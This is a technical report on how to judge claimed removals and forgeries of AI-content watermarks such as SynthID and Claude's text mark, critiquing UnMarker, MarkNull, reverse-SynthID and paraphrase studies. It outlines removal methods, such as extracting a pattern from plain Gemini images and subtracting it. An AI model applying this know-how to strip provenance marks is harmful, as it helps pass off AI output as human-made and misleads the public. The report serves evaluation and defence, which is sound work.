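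Both contests measured quality by the size of pixel changes, which is easy to calculate but may not match how good the picture looks to people. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel may produce a poor score, although few viewers would notice. A small but obvious blemish on a face may barely affect the score.

### "Erasing the Invisible"

The NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference hosted the contest "Erasing the Invisible", whose organisers included people who had worked on *WAVES*. Entrants in the "beige-box" track knew which watermarking method the organisers had used, and those in the "black-box" track did not. The organisers had marked the pictures themselves, so they knew the correct answer for each one.

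They ranked entries by

score = √(A² + Q²),

where *A* is the share of marks still detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%, *Q* measures the damage to the pictures, and lower scores are better. An entry that left 5% of the marks detectable with damage of 0.30 would score 0.304. It would beat an entry that removed every mark with damage of 0.35. A place on this leaderboard therefore doesn't establish a removal rate, whereas every qualifying BOWS entry had removed all the marks.

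The winning team, Shamshad and colleagues, reported removing 95.7% of the marks with negligible loss of quality. When they knew the watermarking method, they rebuilt each picture with a compression model adapted to that picture, then restored the colours. When they didn't, they sorted the pictures by the visible or frequency traces the marks had left, then regenerated each group with a diffusion model. These traces gave clues to the watermarking method, so it was not fully hidden. The result applies to the watermarks the organisers chose and does not show that the same attacks would remove SynthID.

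### Protecting a detector that people need to use

Rate limits work best against attacks that need many queries or target many pictures. At ten checks a day, an attack that needs 30 queries would take only three days, and someone with a single valuable fake could wait that long or split the queries among several accounts. *Evading Watermark based Detection* points out that a social network that blocks marked pictures is in effect a detector, because an attacker can upload a picture and see whether the network accepts it. Gowal and colleagues expect platforms and search engines to check most of the content shared on the web, so a limit on the vendor's own site may restrict only some of the queries an attacker can make.

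A vendor can also look for suspicious series of nearly identical submissions, but only if it can see what people submit. *VOW* proposes hiding submissions from the detection service to protect users' privacy, and acknowledges that the service could then no longer recognise an attack by comparing queries. A newspaper checking an unpublished document may want that privacy.

Another approach is to make the boundary harder to trace. Mansour and Tewfik, in *Secure detection of public watermarks with fractal decision boundaries*, proposed a boundary so jagged that attackers could not estimate its shape from a few points. A detector can also answer partly at random near the threshold. If it said "yes" 55% of the time on one side and 45% on the other, an attacker would need about 270 repeats to tell the sides apart with 95% confidence. This would make the detector less consistent for honest users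 too, because the same borderline picture could get a different answer when checked again.

Keeping the detector private prevents direct queries. A member of the SDMI attack team, writing on the blog Freedom to Tinker (2006), argued that watermarks work best when their location is secret and no publicly available device can detect them. But voters and journalists can't use a private detector to check a picture, and the EU's marking rules are meant to let people recognise AI-generated content. Secrecy also makes claims about the watermark harder to test. *Position* (2026), a paper on watermarks for 3D scenes, reports the argument that public detectors let researchers run the same attacks under the same conditions instead of approximating them through limited access. But it advises against relying on a public detector where security matters.

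A vendor could compromise by publishing only part of a text detector. With the two-key design in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, the vendor can look for an imbalance between the public and private halves of the signal, which suggests that someone has tampered with the public half. This test caught most forgeries by attackers who ignored the private half. Attackers who anticipated the test and could see the public half's token scores still got 45% of their forgeries past both checks. For images, a cryptographic design could in principle be safe to publish in full, but it would need a reliable way to summarize images. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* found that attackers can make current image-summary programs produce matching summaries for different pictures.

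On this evidence, opening a yes/no detector to the public is riskier for images than for text. An attacker can use a few dozen to a few thousand answers to guide an almost invisible change to a picture, but for text the answers add little to what a paraphraser can already do. Vendors have nonetheless opened their image checkers and restricted their text detectors. Leakage may not be their main concern, since a public text detector's ordinary errors could mislead many people even if nobody attacked it.

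## Using the vendor's own detector as the judge

Only the vendor's detector can show that an edit removed or forged the vendor's watermark. By late 2026 anyone could submit an image to such a detector, but only through a website, a programming interface or a chatbot, each of which can add errors.

### Routes to the detectors in late 2026

| Route | Accepts | What it reports | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
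| Google's SynthID Detector site | Images, video, audio | Whether it found SynthID from Google or a partner | Anyone who logs in |
| Gemini, Google Search and Chrome | Images, video, audio | A chat reply on whether Google AI made or edited the file | Anyone who uses them |
| Google Cloud's Content Detection API | Images | Whether AI probably made the picture | Businesses |
| OpenAI's checker and API | Images, audio, PDFs | C2PA metadata and SynthID, separately | Anyone, within usage limits |
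| OpenAI's text detector | Text | Whether it found textGrain | Approved research and academic institutions |
| Anthropic's file checker | Files | Whether the file has a Content Credential from Claude | Anyone |
| Anthropic's text detection API | Text | Whether it found Claude's mark | Approved organisations |

Google opened its SynthID Detector site worldwide on 7 October 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and will soon recognise Apple's. Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public* reports that the site describes a Google file that tests positive as "made or edited" by Google AI. A photograph touched up with Google's tools can therefore get the same result as a fully generated picture. This matters for forgery claims because a mark on a real photograph may be genuine.

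The public site doesn't check text. The 2025 version, which Google opened to journalists and researchers from a waitlist, accepted text and highlighted the parts of an item most likely to carry the watermark, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. Highlighting would help both testers and attackers see which parts of an edited picture still carried the watermark.

Google Cloud's Content Detection API is a poor test of watermark removal. According to InfoQ (2026), it looks for pixel-level artifacts, noise patterns and spectral anomalies in pictures from Google's and other companies' models. It could therefore flag a picture that has lost its watermark but still shows traces of the generator.

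OpenAI's checker recognises only content that OpenAI's tools have processed. A tester can submit a ChatGPT picture to both OpenAI's and Google's detectors, and should report both results. OpenAI advises submitting the original exported file and says that audio clips of 10 to 60 seconds generally work best. If a tester edits a song and submits only three seconds of it, a negative result may come from the clip's length rather than the edit. Meta is also testing a checker, but it recognises only pictures from the company's latest Muse Image models, according to Engadget's *Google's AI detection website is now available*.

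Anthropic's public tool reads only the signed metadata attached to a file, and *Check if a file was made with Claude* states that the tool does not check text. According to Android Authority, Anthropic promised in August 2026 that a text detection service would come "soon". By December, the company was running one as a private preview. Anthropic says the eligible groups are regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some businesses that have to check their own Claude output.

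OpenAI's text detector is open to fewer kinds of applicant. The company is working with a small group of researchers, including Martin Vechev, whose group at ETH Zurich developed the 2024 watermark-stealing attack. Turning on textGrain doesn't give API customers access to the detector. Most people who claim to have removed a text watermark from ChatGPT or Claude therefore can't have checked the result with the vendor's detector, unless an approved organisation did it for them.

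### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and to make the content detectable as artificial. It has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

The article doesn't explicitly require a public detector. That commitment comes from the voluntary code of practice, and 82 organisations had signed the relevant section by August, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Since 2 August, California's AI Transparency Act has required a public detector from any provider that is accessible in the state and has at least a million users. The California law covers images, video and audio but not text, which may partly explain why vendors have opened their media checkers and restricted their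 text detectors.

The transition period affects how to read older tests. An unmarked picture from an established product in October 2026 might have come from a system whose output the provider did not yet have to mark, so it would not show that somebody had removed a watermark or that the provider had broken EU law. Even now, OpenAI's API doesn't add provenance signals to output from models it plans to retire soon, including gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5.

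### How well the detectors recognise unedited content

Indicator and the human-rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 AI companies in August 2026 and tested the ones they found. Seven companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one company's detector correctly identified all the test images from that company's own generator.

A removal test that doesn't run the detector on the pictures before editing will count marks the detector already missed as removed. Suppose a detector finds the mark in 80 of 100 watermarked pictures before an edit and in 60 of them afterward. A tester who looked only at the second result would report that the edit removed 40% of the marks. If the 60 are all among the original 80, the edit removed 20 of 80 detectable marks, or 25%.

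*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) shows that a detection rate can be low even without an attack. The researchers ran 400 images through OpenAI's checker, half real and half from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 model. The checker detected SynthID in 36 of the 200 AI-generated images (18%). The researchers explain that most of the AI-generated images had no watermark, because OpenAI was still introducing SynthID when people made them. They came from Twitter posts, so the platform's processing might also have weakened some marks.

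The 18% therefore isn't SynthID's true positive rate, since nobody knew how many of the 200 images carried a mark. The checker flagged none of the real images, which is reassuring, but a detector with a 1% false positive rate would also flag none of 200 about 13% of the time.

### When the chatbot reports the wrong result

Google's Gemini app can run the genuine detector and still give a wrong answer. In July 2026, Schenk tested this for Lead Stories with a Gemini-generated picture of a robot, a phone photograph of a person, and a short video of each. In each of four chats, Schenk asked about one AI-generated file and one real file, starting with the AI-generated file in two chats and the real file in the other two.

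In all four chats, Gemini repeated the first file's result for the second file. It reported SynthID in a real photograph that followed an AI-generated picture, and no SynthID in an AI-generated picture that followed a real photograph. The error could also carry over from an image to a video. Each time, the chat displayed a notice that Gemini was contacting a detection tool, so the notice did not guarantee that the result was for the right file.

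Reversing the order exposed the fault. If Schenk had always submitted the AI-generated file first, the detector would have appeared to report SynthID in everything. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this.

Results collected through Gemini before the fix are hard to trust unless the tester started a new chat for every file. If someone uploaded an unmarked photograph and then 20 attacked pictures in the same chat, all 20 attacks could have appeared to succeed. Starting a new chat for each file is still a sensible precaution, and using Google's separate website avoids the chatbot.

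In July, Gemini recognised only marks from Google's own tools, although OpenAI had already adopted SynthID. A "no" from Gemini about a ChatGPT picture at that time could not show whether the picture carried OpenAI's mark.

### When metadata decides the answer

Google has added C2PA checks to Gemini, according to EBU Spotlight, a publication of the European Broadcasting Union. Gemini's answer that a picture is AI-made may therefore be based on signed C2PA metadata instead of the SynthID watermark. Editing the picture and saving it as a new file usually removes the metadata, so Gemini's answer might change even if the edit had no effect on the watermark.

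A successful removal can also be mistaken for a failure. If an editing program preserves the metadata, a chatbot may still report AI involvement after the watermark is gone.

A fair comparison uses marked and edited copies that both lack metadata, so that only the watermark can produce a positive result. OpenAI's checker makes this easier because it reports metadata and SynthID separately. A tester should record both results but base the verdict on SynthID alone.

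### "Cannot tell" and "no signal"

Some checks give no usable answer because the detector abstains, the upload fails or the chatbot replies vaguely. Suppose a tester checks 60 edited pictures and gets "no watermark" for 40, "watermark" for 12 and "cannot tell" for 8. Counting the unclear cases as removals gives a removal rate of 80%, while counting them as failed removals gives 67%. Reporting all three counts lets readers see how much the rate depends on the unclear cases.

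When OpenAI's checker finds no supported signal, the file could still have come from an unsupported product or from before OpenAI added marks. Compression, cropping or noise could also have weakened the watermark. A negative result therefore supports a claim of removal only if the tester has already shown that the same file carried a detectable mark.

### Why every result needs a date

Vendors can change a detector without changing its web address or announcing a new version. Google updated its detector after Full Fact reported that the tool had flagged politicians' images, and fixed the fault in Gemini's chat in July 2026. Either kind of change can alter the result for the same file.

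An update to the detector can also reveal whether an attack lowered a picture's score to the level of unmarked pictures or only to just below the threshold. Suppose marked pictures score about 10, unmarked ones score about 0 and the threshold is 5. One attack lowers a marked picture's score to 4 and another lowers it to 0. A yes/no detector returns "no" for both. If the vendor later finds a way to use a threshold of 3 without many more false positives, the detector will flag the first attacked picture but not the second.

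The first attack evaded one version of the detector, and the second removed everything that version measured. Even the second attack might fail if a new decoder measures other features of the same mark. But an update can't recover information that an attack has destroyed, such as a faint signal buried in enough random noise. Resubmitting the attacked files after several months is therefore a useful test of whether a removal lasts.

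A tester should also recheck the untouched copies. If the results for both the attacked picture and its untouched copy change from "watermark" to "no watermark" between March and May, the detector is the likely cause. If only the attacked picture's result changes, the new version of the detector probably handles that attack differently. Google can also change the encoder, so an attack that worked on pictures from March may fail on pictures generated in May. A tester should record when the product generated each picture and when the detector checked it.

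### UnMarker's result on SynthID

UnMarker, a frequency-based attack developed at the University of Waterloo, produced one of the first widely reported results against SynthID. According to United Nations University, Andre Kassis, who led the research, told The Register that the attack cut SynthID's detection rate from 100% to around 21%. If both rates came from the same pictures, UnMarker removed about 79% of the detectable marks. The university's own release, *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, says only that the method worked more than half the time on models including Google's.

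The 100% starting rate is valuable because it means the researchers checked the pictures before attacking them. But United Nations University's article doesn't explain how they got access to Google's detector, how many pictures they used or when they ran the checks. It also includes no response from Google.

It is unclear whether or how Kassis and Hengartner had access to the vendor's detector, because the public site did not exist yet. They wrote that vendors restricted detectors to trusted companies or employees, and they designed UnMarker to work without one, but they still needed a detector to measure the result. How much weight the 21% deserves depends heavily on whether they used an official interface, got help from someone with access, or used a substitute detector.

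United Nations University's article also wrongly describes any detection rate below 50% as no better than random chance. That would be true of a detector that flagged half of all unmarked pictures. If SynthID's false positive rate were 0.1%, the detector would flag about 210 of 1,000 attacked pictures and only one of 1,000 unmarked ones. A positive result would still be strong evidence of a watermark, although the detector would miss most of the attacked pictures.

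### MarkNull's result on SynthID

Cao and colleagues tested MarkNull and rival attacks on SynthID in a much smaller experiment than their main one. They generated 20 pictures with Google's Imagen 3, applied nine attacks, and asked Gemini in its fast mode whether the results carried SynthID. Eight attacks, including both versions of MarkNull and UnMarker, succeeded on all 20 pictures. Regeneration by compression, which uses a variational autoencoder, failed on all 20.

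The results table has no row for the original pictures or for unmarked ones. The failed attack partly makes up for the missing originals, because Gemini reported SynthID in all 20 pictures edited that way. If those answers were reliable, the originals almost certainly carried the mark. Lost metadata can't easily explain the results, because the failed attack would normally have stripped it too.

The larger problem is that some answers may have belonged to the wrong picture. In describing the experiment, Cao and colleagues don't give the date of the checks or mention using a separate chat for each picture. All nine attacks scored exactly 0% or exactly 100%, as they would if the 20 pictures from each attack were uploaded in one chat while Gemini had the fault that Schenk found.

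Attacks that worked every time would produce the same table, so the pattern doesn't prove that the fault affected the results. But if each of the eight successful attacks had a true removal rate of 95%, and the results were independent, the chance of 160 removals in 160 attempts would be less than 1 in 3,000. The same attacks also varied widely in strength against the published watermarks in the main experiment.

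The UnMarker result adds to the doubt. If SynthID still recognised 21% of pictures after that attack, as Kassis reported, it would miss all of 20 independent pictures less than 1% of the time. The two teams may have used different pictures, settings or versions of the detector. Their reported speeds on similar hardware also differ, with Kassis giving a maximum of two minutes per picture and Cao and colleagues measuring more than 700 seconds.

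Compression may have failed because Google trained SynthID to withstand this kind of reconstruction, or because compression changed the pictures least of all the attacks. It scored 4.07 on Cao and colleagues' combined quality score, where higher is better, compared with 3.87 for MarkNull, 2.86 for UnMarker and 1.21 for the most damaging attack. Cao and colleagues argue that MarkNull defeats marks added to finished pictures because passing a picture through an autoencoder filters out most of such a mark, but here an autoencoder alone removed none of the marks. MarkNull's success would therefore have to come from its changes to the latent or from differences between the two autoencoders.

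The Waterloo researchers had already reported their SynthID results in 2025, so Cao and colleagues are wrong to call their work the first study of a commercial AI image watermark's resistance to removal. They also cite the UnMarker paper.

Even if all of Gemini's answers were correct, 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true removal rate of about 86%. The experiment gives good reason to test MarkNull properly against SynthID, and Google's public site now makes that possible. Rechecking the 20 originals, the 180 attacked pictures and the 20 untouched copies would take 220 checks, or 22 days for one user at ten checks a day.

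### What a vendor can still find after a "no"

A negative answer from a public detector doesn't show that the vendor can't identify the picture. The vendor may still be able to recognize the payload, for example. Google's site reports whether it detects SynthID, but not what the payload decoder reads. Suppose a vendor uses 1,000 different 136-bit payloads, and the decoder's output from an attacked picture matches one of them in 100 bits. If the decoder's output bits on unmarked pictures behaved like coin flips, a match that close to any of the 1,000 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 pictures. But the payload is usually more fragile than the detection signal, so it will rarely survive an attack that defeats detection.

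Another version of the detector may also give a different result. The vendor might use a lower threshold for its own investigations than for a public website, because trained staff can review the extra false positives. A partner's mark may behave differently from the one on Google's own pictures. Anyone who reports a removal should therefore name the product that made the picture and the detector used to check it, instead of claiming to have removed "SynthID" in general.

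The stored fingerprints that Gowal and colleagues describe would be the hardest of these defences for an attacker to avoid. Matching a picture to its fingerprint doesn't use the watermark, so removing the watermark doesn't prevent a match. An attacker has to change the picture enough to change its fingerprint, but most attackers want the picture to look the same.

Scale makes this harder for the vendor. SynthID had marked more than 20 billion items by the time Google added image checks to the Gemini app, according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. If a vendor stored 20 billion fingerprints and wanted at most one false match in 1,000 searches, two unrelated pictures could match only about once in 20 trillion comparisons. Generated pictures often resemble each other, especially when many people use similar prompts, so some false matches would be hard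 to avoid. The vendor could reduce them by having a person check the candidates the search finds.

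## Testing against a detector that is not the vendor's

Many tests of AI watermarks use a substitute detector, often because the public cannot use the real one. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* offers checks for those three kinds of file but not for text, and OpenAI and Anthropic let only approved organisations check text. Testers of Google's SynthID image watermark have had less need of a substitute since 20 November 2025, when Google opened its image check to all Gemini app users. Yet five months later, the developer behind a widely reported attempt to decode SynthID relied on a detector they had built themselves.

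What a substitute's result can show depends on how closely the substitute is related to the vendor's detector.

| Substitute detector | What its score measures | What a lower score after an edit shows |
|---|---|---|
| Home-made, built from the vendor's outputs | Match with a pattern the tester found | The edit changed that pattern, which may not be the watermark |
| Reimplemented with other keys | Strength of a mark the tester added | The edit weakens the published method under the tester's settings |
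| Sister version from the same vendor | Strength of a closely related mark | The edit would probably weaken the vendor's current mark too |
| General AI-content detector | Signs that a machine made the item | The item looks less machine-made |

Results from a home-made detector are the hardest to interpret because its developer has to show separately that it responds to the watermark, by comparing it with the vendor's detector. If the two agree closely, the developer can screen many attacks with the home-made detector and use the vendor's only for the final check.

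With a reimplementation, the tester knows which texts are marked, because the tester chose them, and can produce unmarked ones from the same model. This control makes a reimplementation good for comparing one edit with another. The removal rate is less likely to carry over to a commercial product, because it depends on the model, the length of the texts and the scoring rule. A reimplementation also can't read the vendor's own marks, so it will return "no watermark" for text from Gemini or Claude both before and after an edit.

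Sister versions include SynthID-O, the image watermark that Google offers to partners, and older releases of a vendor's detector. They are the closest substitutes for the vendor's current detector, but their results can still differ from its results, as those of two of Google's scoring methods for SynthID-Text did on Jovanović and colleagues' forgeries. A test on a sister version is therefore a good basis for predicting how the vendor's detector will perform, but not a measurement of its performance.

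### The reverse-SynthID project

In April 2026 a developer with the username Aloshdenny published a project called reverse-SynthID and claimed to have decoded Google's image watermark. Weatherbed (2026) described the method in The Verge article *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* The developer asked Gemini for 200 plain black or white pictures and averaged them to estimate the strength and phase of the leftover pattern at each frequency. A program then partly subtracted this pattern from other pictures. The developer also claimed that people could forge the mark by inserting it into pictures Google's AI had not made.

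The project's documentation reports a 90% detection rate for the project's own detector. It also reports that the removal program cut the energy at the pattern's main frequencies by 75.8% and their phase coherence by 91.4%. All three figures concern the pattern the developer extracted, and none comes from Google's detector.

The documentation doesn't explain how the developer measured the 90% rate or how often the detector flags unmarked pictures. If nine in ten test pictures carried a mark, a program that labelled every picture "marked" would also be right 90% of the time. The developer had no unmarked Gemini pictures for comparison, so the detector may have learned to recognise Gemini's pictures rather than the watermark.

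By the project's own measure, the 75.8% fall in energy left the waves at about half their original strength. A wave's energy is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so 24.2% of the energy corresponds to √0.242, or 49%, of the amplitude. The fall in coherence is more impressive. If coherence started near 1, it ended near 0.09, which is about what random phases would produce across the project's 88 test pictures. The program does seem to have disrupted the pattern it targeted.

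### Why the test was circular

The program was almost certain to disrupt the pattern that the project measures, because it works by subtracting that pattern. A test is circular when the attack and the detector share an assumption about what the watermark is, because the attack can then pass the test even if the assumption is wrong.

A simple model shows the problem. Treat a marked picture *y*, the extracted pattern *p* and the real watermark *w* as long lists of numbers, with *p* and *w* scaled to length 1. A home-made detector multiplies the picture by the pattern, pixel by pixel, and adds up the results to get the score p·y. If the removal program subtracts an amount *a* of the pattern, the new score is

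p·(y − ap) = p·y − a.

The score falls by *a* whatever the pattern really is. If the vendor's detector looked for *w* in the same way, its new score would be

w·(y − ap) = w·y − a(w·p),

so the change would depend on w·p, the overlap between the extracted pattern and the real watermark. Suppose both scores start at 10, the overlap is 0.1 and the program subtracts 9 units. The home-made score falls to 1, a drop of 90%. The vendor's score falls to 9.1, a drop of 9%. Google's real detector is a neural network and more complicated than this, but it could respond just as weakly to the loss of the wrong pattern.

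The same procedure can appear to remove a watermark from images that never had one. Camera sensors leave a faint fixed pattern in their photographs. Someone could average 200 photographs from one camera to extract this pattern, subtract it from the camera's other photographs, and truthfully report a 90% fall in the pattern's strength.

A result is good evidence for a claim only if it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose a program that removes SynthID would produce a large drop on its developer's own detector 95% of the time, and a program aimed at the wrong pattern would do so 90% of the time. Seeing the drop then multiplies the odds that the program works by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which would raise a 20% probability to about 21%.

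Tuning can also make a test circular. If developers try many versions of an attack and keep the one that scores best on their own detector, they may be exploiting that detector's peculiarities.

### A pattern that repeats every 16 pixels

The frequencies the project lists are a reason to doubt that its pattern is SynthID. The calculation here is original to this report.

For pictures of 1,536 by 2,816 pixels, the documentation lists four main frequencies. In each, the number of waves along a side is a multiple of one-sixteenth of that side's length in pixels, which is 96 for the shorter side and 176 for the longer.

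Any pattern that repeats every 16 pixels would give frequencies like these. Shifting a picture by 16 pixels along a side of *N* pixels multiplies its Fourier term at frequency *k* by e^(−2πi·16k/N). If the pattern repeats every 16 pixels, the shift changes nothing, so this factor must equal 1 wherever the term isn't zero. That happens only when 16k/N is a whole number, so *k* must be a multiple of N/16.

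Only one in 16,896 frequencies (96 × 176) meets this condition in both directions. Four frequencies picked independently at random would all meet it about once in 80 million billion tries, so coincidence is not a realistic explanation.

Several ordinary processes work in blocks of this size. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and into units of 16 by 16 when it stores colour at half the resolution. Many image generators first produce a small grid of numbers and enlarge it by a fixed factor, often 8 or 16, which can leave a faint repeating texture. A tester should therefore expect the four frequencies from compression or the generator even if there were no watermark. But a watermark encoder is also a neural network and could leave its own 16-pixel repeat, so the calculation doesn't rule out SynthID.

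The developer could easily test whether compression explains the peaks by taking ordinary photographs of the same size, saving them with the same compression and looking for peaks at the same four frequencies. If the peaks appeared, compression would be enough to explain them. If they didn't, the generator and the watermark would both remain possible causes. The calculation applies to only one picture size, so the patterns the project found at other sizes could have a different cause.

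### What the developer and Google said

The developer, Aloshdenny, gave a more modest account than the project's figures, saying the best result was to "confuse the decoder enough that it gives up", without deleting the mark. Punto Informatico took this to mean that the decoder no longer gave a definite answer. If so, the edit caused an abstention, not a removal. If Google's detector had instead reported no watermark, the edit would count as a removal even if traces of the signal survived. The developer's statement doesn't establish which happened or how often. The caption to a before-and-after picture in Weatherbed's article describes the edit as enough to fool detectors, but doesn't specify which ones.

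Google rejected the claim. Its spokesperson Myriam Khan told The Verge, "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks." Because of the word "systematically", the statement doesn't rule out occasional removals, and it included no test results. Weatherbed, who hadn't tried the tool, judged that unskilled users could not yet download something that would reliably remove or add the mark.

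Google's detector was already available in the Gemini app, so the developer could have reported how many pictures it recognised before and after the edit. A forgery test could have been more informative. If adding the extracted pattern to photographs straight from a camera made Google's detector detect SynthID, the pattern would almost certainly contain part of the real signal. A failed forgery would prove less, because Google trained SynthID to vary with the picture and a copied pattern might not suit the photograph.

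As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such counts for reverse-SynthID. Any test of it in the Gemini app before mid-July would also have needed a new chat for each picture, because of the fault Schenk found.

Blockchain.News' *Google SynthID Watermark Under Fire* (2026) reports a 16% evasion rate for version 2 of the method and attributes the figure to a thread on X by an account called God of Prompt. The article doesn't identify the detector used. It connects the result with 123,000 pairs of images, but checking that many pictures in a chat app at one a minute would take 85 days without a break. The project's own documentation reports that version 2 lowered detection confidence by about 0%.

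The article is also careless with its other main figure. It first reports, correctly, that UnMarker reduced SynthID's detection rate to about 21%, but then describes 21% as the share of pictures that evaded detection. Nobody should cite the 16% as a removal rate for SynthID, because it has no traceable test behind it.

### Two conflicting results for SynthID-Text

Researchers who reimplement a published watermark avoid most of this circularity, because they know the mark is there and have the right detector for it. A poorly chosen detection threshold can still make their results misleading. Two papers tested whether rewriting removes SynthID-Text, and their headline figures differ widely. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) found that paraphrasing erased 58 of 59 detected marks (98.3%), while *Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reported a 14%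 success rate for its best attack.

Neither team tested Google's service. Tamim and Khan used the version of SynthID-Text in MarkLLM, an open-source toolkit, and say they cannot make claims about Google's production system. Ng and colleagues ran their experiments on a single graphics card of their own.

Tamim and Khan wanted to know whether watermark evidence would stand up in court. They used Google's open Gemma model to generate 30 watermarked texts of only 50 tokens each. Their detector reported a watermark if the score was above 0.53, no watermark if it was below 0.47, and "uncertain" in between. Before any editing, it detected the watermark in six of the 30 texts (20%) and returned "uncertain" for the other 24.

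A smaller language model then paraphrased each text repeatedly. The researchers discarded paraphrases that strayed too far from the original meaning or changed too little, which left 236. Of these, 59 came from texts that the detector had originally recognised. The 98.3% figure is therefore based on only six texts, with about ten paraphrases of each. If those six were unusually fragile, having several paraphrases of each would not reveal it.

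Most of the 58 "removals" were also abstentions. Tamim and Khan report that 23.7% of the 236 paraphrases, or 56 texts, went from "watermarked" to "uncertain". The detector labeled only the other two "not watermarked".

The detector also falsely flagged 10 of 184 paraphrases of unmarked human writing (5.4%), including a standard sentence from typing tests. At that rate, 30 unmarked texts would produce one or two positives, so one or two of the six original detections might have been due to chance. A text that barely passes a threshold by chance will often fall below it after any change.

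The low starting rate comes from this set-up, not from SynthID-Text in general. The scores of 50-token texts vary a lot by chance, and most of them fall within a wide "uncertain" band. Tamim and Khan cite WaterPark, an earlier benchmark by Liang and colleagues, in which the detector recognised 99.8% of unedited SynthID texts, 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation. The WaterPark figures are probably a better guide for longer passages, although they too come from a reimplementation.

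### Why complete erasure would score only 50%

Ng and colleagues had the opposite problem. They averaged the g-values of each text generated from 100 prompts, with and without the watermark. Marked texts had a mean score of 0.563 and unmarked ones 0.501, so the two groups were well separated. But they counted an attack as successful only if it pushed a text's score below 0.5, which is slightly lower than the unmarked mean.

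The median score of their unmarked texts was 0.500, so this test would wrongly count about half of them as watermarked. An attack that completely removed the watermark would make texts score like unmarked ones, so its reported success rate would be about 50%. An attack would have to invert the watermark to do much better.

A threshold between the two groups gives very different results. At 0.52, the detector would flag about 2% of unmarked texts and more than 99% of marked ones. The estimates in the table are calculated from the means and standard deviations that Ng and colleagues report, assuming normally distributed scores.

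| Edit | Mean score | Share below 0.50 | Estimated share below 0.52 | Grammar errors per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, marked text | 0.563 | 0% | under 1% | 2.3 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.510 | 11% | 87% | 24.4 |
| Swapping words | 0.512 | 9% | 81% | 9.9 |
| Deleting words | 0.514 | 3% | 75% | 5.5 |
| Translating into German and back | 0.526 | 2% | 32% | 2.2 |
| Rewriting with the Pegasus model | 0.538 | 14% | 32% | 0.1 |
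| Rewriting with the BART model | 0.544 | 3% | 15% | 0.9 |
| None, unmarked text | 0.501 | about 50% | 98% | 2.7 |

The threshold affects how the attacks rank as well as their removal rates. Ng and colleagues conclude that Pegasus, a paraphrasing model, was the most effective attack on SynthID-Text. At a threshold of 0.52, replacing words with synonyms would remove far more marks than Pegasus, but it left more than ten times as many grammar errors as in the original texts, so many of those removals would fail a quality test.

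Pegasus leads under the original rule because its scores vary so widely. They ranged from 0.425 to 0.650, and the highest was above the score of any original marked text. The scores vary this much possibly because Pegasus shortened the texts, and a shorter text has a noisier average. Some of its rewrites may have fallen below 0.5 by chance, without losing more of the mark than the others did.

The two papers' data can also be compared directly on another watermark, Unigram, which uses one fixed list of favoured words. Ng and colleagues counted a Pegasus rewrite as a success only if the detection score fell below 0, and report success on 23% of Unigram texts. The highest score after rewriting was 3.54, and Tamim and Khan required a score of 4 before their detector reported a mark. By that standard, Pegasus defeated the detector on every text. Tamim and Khan's own paraphrases had the same result,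 as all 41 that started from detected Unigram texts lost the mark.

The same rewritten texts can yield a removal rate of 23% or 100%. To interpret either figure, readers need to know how often the detector flags unmarked texts at the chosen threshold and how many of the marked texts it recognised before rewriting.

### Claude watermark removers with nothing to test against

In August 2026, developers advertised removers for Claude's text watermark before the public had any way to detect it. On 12 August, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press release might carry an AI signature even if a communications team had used Claude only to tidy or translate it. A day later, SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) described new web tools, established services for evading AI detection,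 and a project that more than 4,500 users had starred, or bookmarked, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Those users could not check whether the project worked.

According to SC Media, many of the tools strip metadata or hidden characters, which is much easier than changing the model's word choices. Anthropic states that its watermark adds nothing to the text and uses no hidden characters, so a tool could accurately report that it had deleted a dozen invisible characters and leave the watermark just as strong. SC Media also reports that some developers admitted their tools couldn't yet do the rewriting needed to remove the watermark.

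Most Claude text that people pasted into a remover in the week of 14 August was probably unmarked. On that date, Anthropic was still writing that "future" Claude models would carry a watermark. Anthropic's *Machine-readable marks in Claude-generated content* explains that models launched on or after 2 August support marking from the start, and that the company was working to add it to older ones. If the text was unmarked, even a perfect detector would have found no watermark in the output, whether or not the remover worked.

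Services that already sold ways to evade AI detection could at least cite lower scores from general detectors such as Pangram, but those scores are not evidence that Claude's watermark is gone.

Some of these products may still work if they rewrite a text thoroughly. Anthropic accepts that replacing every word will remove the mark, although light editing probably won't remove it completely. To claim that a tool works better than an ordinary paraphrase, its developer would need to show that it removes the mark with fewer changes, which only Anthropic's detector could confirm.

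### When a general detector learns the watermark

General AI-content detectors have no watermark key, but they can accidentally learn to respond to watermarks. Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, studied this in AI-generated speech detectors. Some speech generators mark everything they produce, while recordings of real people carry no mark. A detector trained on both can learn to treat a watermark as a sign of fake speech instead of learning what synthetic speech sounds like.

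To test this, the researchers trained two detectors that differed only in whether the fake speech in their training data carried PerTh, a watermark from Resemble AI, where Müller also works. They then added PerTh to real recordings. The detector trained on watermarked fakes wrongly flagged 58% of these recordings as fake, compared with 0.3% for the other detector. It also missed 80% of fakes without the watermark, while the other missed 37%.

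They found a milder version of the problem in a commercial detector. For each of several watermarks, they submitted 100 clips of real English speech to the detector through its public interface.

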